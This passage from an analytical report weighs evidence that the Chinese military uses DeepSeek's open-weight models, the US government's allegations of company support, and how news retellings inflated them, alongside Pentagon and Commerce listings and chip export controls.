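The clearest case of actual use is medical. The general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, the PLA command responsible for defending Beijing, announced in early 2025 that it had put R1-70B into its systems to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The Independent reported that all the data stayed on local servers, which is consistent with an institution running open weights itself. Judging by the name, this was probably again the model built on Meta's Llama.

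This is better evidence than a tender because the hospital itself described a system it had installed. The hospital had no product to sell, although it may have wanted to look modern, since hospitals all over China were announcing the same thing at the time. It is not known how often its doctors consult the model or whether it helps them.

The Independent also reported that DeepSeek is used by the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and by the bodies that organise civilian support for the military. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, lists personnel management as another use. These reports are not separate confirmations, because FDD (2025) summarises a South China Morning Post article of 23 March 2025, 王 cites the same article for DeepSeek's use in military hospitals, and The Independent's account closely resembles it.

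The best evidence on intelligence work comes from a supplier, TRS Information Technology. Its 2024 annual report lists "multiple defense departments", the PLA National Defense University and NUDT among the customers for its open-source intelligence model, which Recorded Future says TRS derived from a system with a DeepSeek model at its core. TRS has a reason to exaggerate, but naming customers in an annual report is riskier than making a general claim in a brochure, because investors rely on the report and the customers can contradict it. Recorded Future concluded from these claims that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence, which seems about right.

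In May 2025 a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential to provide new methods for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau count this as support from a top engineer. The institute belongs to a state-owned aircraft maker, not to the PLA, and the engineer's remark could refer to anything from searching the literature to helping design a wing.

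## Did DeepSeek itself help, and how did the claims grow?

People often merge the claim that China's military uses DeepSeek's models with the claim that the company helps the military. Almost all the public evidence concerns the first claim, and the military can use the models without the company's help because their weights are open.

### The State Department's allegation

The second claim rests on a senior State Department official who spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025. The official said that DeepSeek's support for military and intelligence operations "goes above and beyond open-source access" to its models. Reuters reported allegations that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, and had tried to obtain restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.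 The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in obtaining the chips.

The accusation about technology services is the one most directly about helping the army, but it is vague. It could mean that DeepSeek's engineers adapted a model for a weapons laboratory, or only that an institute paid for an ordinary account. In the published interview, the official did not name an institute, a contract or a date, and the State Department released no evidence alongside the interview.

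The department apparently gave Voice of America a fuller account the next day. Turkistan Press' *It was reported that DeepSeek supports China's military and espionage activities* (2025) is a second-hand summary, so its details need caution. It lists four kinds of evidence:

- Chinese media had praised DeepSeek's contribution to the work of military units;
- DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in military and defence purchasing lists;
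- the company had collaborated on AI research with institutions tied to the military;
- its researchers had affiliations with institutions under US sanctions.

Free downloads could account for the first two. The fourth is weak evidence because the United States has sanctioned several leading Chinese technical universities, and any large Chinese AI company would recruit from them. Joint research would be much better evidence, since the company would have to take part. If it led to published papers, officials could cite them without exposing an intelligence source.

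In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the charge to Reuters in nearly the same words but added no evidence. Calcalist's *China's next-generation weapons*, a reprint of the investigation, quotes the statement. The charge may be true, but without public proof nobody outside the government can check it.

Chinese law makes the charge more plausible. It requires companies to hand over data when the government asks. In a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar argued that the law compels all companies to cooperate with state intelligence. But a legal duty to help does not show that anyone asked DeepSeek for military help, or that it gave any.

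DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions in June or October 2025, but a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, told a news conference on 26 June that China objected to "any slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). In the brief rebuttal published by the state-run China Daily, Zhang did not say whether DeepSeek had worked for PLA institutes.

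### The precedent of Meta's Llama

An army needs little help from the maker of an open-weight model, as an earlier case shows. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no authorisation to use its models, but the researchers could still download the weights and train the model further on military material.

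The same could be true of every tender, patent and paper that names DeepSeek. But the two companies' positions differ, because Meta publicly objected and DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law.

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

The detailed evidence of technical help in Moolenaar's letter of 28 January 2026 is about Nvidia helping DeepSeek. According to Nvidia records that Moolenaar quoted, Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the hardware. DeepSeek then trained V3 in only 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running for about 116 days. Nellis noted that Nvidia had designed the H800 for China and sold it there until the United States restricted it in 2023.

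The records cover 2024, when "nothing in the public record flagged [DeepSeek] as a military contractor," Moolenaar said. He therefore did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the PLA. He argued that even Nvidia could not tell whether the military would end up using a Chinese customer's work.

Moolenaar cited published work, the Jamestown study and the FDD policy brief, for the connection between DeepSeek and the PLA. The brief itself summarises a newspaper article. The letter's wording also varies. In the opening paragraph, DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems. On the next page, PLA bodies have "reportedly begun deploying" its models, and the examples are military hospitals and units that plan the mobilisation of civilian resources.

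The committee's publicity went further than the letter. A press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2026), described Nvidia products as used by DeepSeek "and then procured by" the PLA, but the letter describes no such purchase. Channels TV's *Nvidia AI Tech ‘Powering China’s Military’* (2026) quoted a post in which the committee warned of Nvidia technology that "ends up powering China's military". The same post included the narrower, better-supported statement that Nvidia's products had supported an AI model used by the PLA.

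This difference affects which export rules would work. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to tighten its rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, so that military users could not gain "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek". The public evidence shows only that PLA units gained access to a model. A rule on who may use a chip could keep a military unit out of a Chinese company's data centre, but the unit could still download a model that the company trained there and published.

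### How retellings changed the claims

Claims grew in much the same way when news outlets condensed Reuters' reports. Notebookcheck's *DeepSeek allegedly bypassed U.S. export controls on Nvidia chips*, Ukrainian News, Taiwan News and Army Recognition all credited Reuters, but each made a claim that Reuters had not.

| What Reuters reported | How it was retold |
|---|---|
| An official said that procurement records "referenced" DeepSeek more than 150 times | DeepSeek "has worked more than 150 times" on projects for the PLA and other defence bodies (Notebookcheck) |
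| The figure came from one State Department official | The figure came from "US intelligence" (Ukrainian News) |
| A dozen PLA tenders indicated use of DeepSeek models | China is "standardizing on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA" (Army Recognition) |
| A PLA tender of November 2024 asked for robot dogs, with no mention of DeepSeek | Robot dogs appear among the projects in an article about DeepSeek and autonomous weapons (Taiwan News) |

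Notebookcheck's change is the most serious because it turns 150 mentions of DeepSeek by buyers into 150 military projects that DeepSeek worked on. Buyers can name DeepSeek without the company's knowledge, but it would have to know about projects it worked on. Notebookcheck also leaves out that Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

Army Recognition had described Norinco's vehicle at the fair without mentioning DeepSeek. After the October investigation, it credited Reuters with documenting "early field uses", although Reuters had called the extent of deployment a state secret. A dozen tenders do not amount to standardisation either, which would normally mean deciding to equip units with one family of models. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA was also requesting models from Alibaba and iFlytek, another Chinese AI company. Army Recognition also explained how DeepSeek could help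 the CS/VP16B detect obstacles and plan small route changes, but cited no test of either.

The robot-dog tender came out two months before R1. DeepSeek had already released earlier models, so a supplier could have used one, but Reuters did not connect the tender to the company. Taiwan News probably linked the two by accident when it moved from a paragraph on DeepSeek tenders to a list of "projects cited". Reuters had drawn that list from all the papers, patents and tenders it had collected.

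Both Army Recognition and Taiwan News left out Reuters' warning that it could not establish whether all the products had been built. Reuters had also written that it could not verify the Xi'an researchers' claim about 10,000 scenarios, and Taiwan News applied that caveat to several claims at once. DroneXL (2025) repeated that Reuters could not confirm whether anyone had fulfilled the robot-dog tender, and reported that DeepSeek and Norinco had not replied. China Daily, which had an obvious interest in doing so, repeated that Reuters could not verify the figure of 150.

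Headlines tended to be less precise than their articles. The Decoder accurately wrote that several army procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek, but its headline called DeepSeek a "key AI partner" in Chinese military research. "Partner" implies that DeepSeek took part in the research, but Reuters' documents showed only that researchers and buyers wanted or used its models.

### The Pentagon's list

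In December 2025 nine Republican lawmakers, several of them committee chairs, asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi* (Han) named 16 of the companies in their request. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added five of those 16 to the list, including the robot maker Unitree. It also added Alibaba and Baidu, but not DeepSeek.

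This omission does not show that DeepSeek lacks military ties. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's guide to the update, explains that a listed company must have one of several specified ties to the Chinese military, security services or defence industry, and must also operate "directly or indirectly in the United States". In the same update, the Pentagon removed ten entities because they failed the second test, without finding that their military ties had ended. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Its American users might count as indirect operations, but the Pentagon has not publicly explained why it left the company out.

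A listing would not have proved the State Department's allegation either. The definition covers ownership, affiliation and contributions to the defence industry, so a company can qualify without supplying AI to a PLA unit. Alibaba is on the list, though Reuters found far fewer PLA tenders that mentioned its Qwen models than tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco was already on the list, and the update added six of its subsidiaries.

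The word "blacklist" also overstates the legal effects. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. American companies may still do business with the listed companies.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List would affect DeepSeek more directly, because US companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and the government usually refuses. On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but that the administration had held off on adding it and more than 100 other companies. The Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* carries the full report, which relies on two unnamed people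 familiar with the matter.

Reuters did not report why the committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. As background, it repeated the official's allegation of military support and the allegation about shell companies. Either or both could have been the reason for the decision. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) nevertheless cited support for military and intelligence operations as the reason in its headline.

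Other retellings distorted the story further. OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, applied the concern about military support to all the companies. Reuters had given different reasons for some of them, such as supplying Russian drones and selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. The News International's *DeepSeek avoids US blacklist as Washington cracks down* (2026) had a headline about a crackdown on more than 100 firms, although according to its text the government had postponed action against them as well.

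The delay had more to do with trade diplomacy than with doubts about the case against DeepSeek. Commerce added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, according to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). It then added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. Because the pause covered every company, it is not evidence of how strong the case against DeepSeek was. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security. A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a "positive signal" for relations.

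As of 5 December 2026, the press releases on the *News and Updates* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs the list, included no DeepSeek listing. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek has not been listed, because the page also omits the additions made in October 2025.

Washington has acted on related complaints without having to show that DeepSeek had helped the PLA. In September 2026 US officials accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of using American models to train their own, an accusation China called groundless, as reported in Business Today's *China Dismisses Claims Chinese AI Firms “Copying” US Technology* (2026). The ban on DeepSeek's products in federal civilian agencies followed in October. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips in third countries. In 2025 the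 State Department official had accused DeepSeek of seeking this kind of access, though the press release for the rule does not mention the company.

### Would chip controls make a difference?

The best argument for alarm holds even if DeepSeek did not cooperate with the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick argue that China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government, and that the PLA is seeking them for military work. Many of these laboratories, including DeepSeek, trained their models on American-designed chips. If export controls slow the laboratories, the PLA will get weaker models.

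PLA units have also sought American chips for themselves. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2025 request for a server with Nvidia H20s, in addition to the laboratory's request for sixteen H100s. A year earlier, another unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, roughly what 10,000 processor cores provide in six weeks, from a supplier that could also offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. These are among hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how much of this hardware the PLA uses, and that many notices require Chinese technology instead.

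Nvidia told Reuters that the PLA could meet all its needs with domestic chips and still have "millions to spare". Its spokesman John Rizzo said that small quantities of old, second-hand chips do not "enable anything new". Nvidia earns money from sales to China, so it has a strong reason to take this view, but its point about quantity is sound. An army can run an existing model on a few machines, and export controls are poor at stopping such small numbers.

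Military researchers evidently still find Nvidia's chips useful. Reuters identified 35 patent applications from NUDT and the "Seven Sons" universities that referred to A100s, and 15 AI-related ones that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who heads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

Nvidia's argument also does not address McFaul and Bresnick's main point. Even if the PLA never bought another American chip, it could use models that commercial laboratories had trained on them. The dispute therefore depends on how much controls slow those laboratories, which PLA tenders cannot show. Controls can also affect only future models, so the PLA can keep R1 whatever Washington does about the next generation of chips.

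The United States is doing much the same, which is another reason to doubt the alarm. Reuters noted that the US military aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies openly agreed to work for their country's military, and no one has publicly documented a similar agreement by DeepSeek. The PLA's interest in commercial models looks ordinary by comparison, but it could still harm the United States, which would have reason to limit a rival's access to better models even if DeepSeek had never worked for the army.
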